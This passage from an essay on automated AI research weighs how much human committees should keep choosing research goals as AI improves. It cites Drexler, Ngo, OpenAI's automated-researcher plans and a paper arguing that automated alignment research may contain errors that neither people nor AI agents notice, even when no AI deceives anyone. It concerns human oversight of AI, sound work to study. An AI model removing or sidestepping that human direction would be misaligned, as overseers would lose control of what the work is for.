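| Choose a method | The ideas that Chen and colleagues collected | Mostly AI services | Habit, where a good score exists |
| Decide what counts as success | The tests that Chen and colleagues chose | People, with AI advice | Partly design, partly weakness |
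| Approve the question and goals | The system of Zheng and colleagues | People | Mostly design |
| Allow a treatment or deploy a model | Medical regulators, and OpenAI's management | People | Law and policy |

People currently do more than Drexler assigned to them. He expected AI services to monitor and criticise other services, so he could welcome AI taking over the first two roles. The later roles matter more to his argument, which requires people to keep deciding what the work is for even when AI could choose well.

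AI may already be improving at some of these choices. gentic.news, summarising Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, reports that the best model's suggestion for the next step in a research session beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Choosing the next step in a session is a much smaller decision than choosing the next year's research question. Still, if Anthropic's researchers stop making such choices as models become better at them, that would suggest the researchers had made them only because AI was worse at making them.

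The reasons people give for overruling AI would be more informative. If a drug company's committee rejects a proposed experiment because the equipment couldn't detect the effect, it is correcting a mistake that a better model would have caught. The committee might also reject a stronger drug because patients would rather have fewer side effects, a choice that better predictions don't settle. A company could record these reasons for several years and see whether people still overrule the AI over preferences like these after they rarely need to correct its technical mistakes.

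Researchers could also test the value of human choice directly by giving 40 research programmes the same AI services and budget. In half of them, committees would choose among the AI's proposals, while the rest would automatically carry out the AI's top proposal. After two years, judges who didn't know which programmes had committees would compare the results. If the programmes with committees did better, people would be contributing useful judgement. If both groups did equally well, people could keep the final say with little loss in performance, as Drexler expects. If the programmes with committees did worse, companies would have a reason to remove the committees, as Ngo predicts.

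The results might differ between fields. An agent that can test a training method in 30 minutes can feasibly try 150 of them. If each attempt needed a three-month animal study, 150 attempts in a row would take more than 37 years. A biomedical programme therefore depends far more on choosing experiments well at the start, and human direction could remain valuable there long after it stopped helping with quick experiments on small models.

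Under OpenAI's plans, people would make fewer choices. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher working under human supervision by March 2028. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center", with systems that work coherently and indefinitely (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). People could still set the questions for such a lab, but it would no longer return to them after each bounded task.

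Some research is also hard for people to judge. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that some safety research questions have no clear criteria for success, and that a convincing answer to one could contain a serious error that neither people nor agents notice. They think this could happen even if no AI was trying to deceive anyone. The graders of the two rejected papers had the unusual advantage of having already spent months answering the same question themselves. A committee that asks AI to investigate something new won't have that experience.
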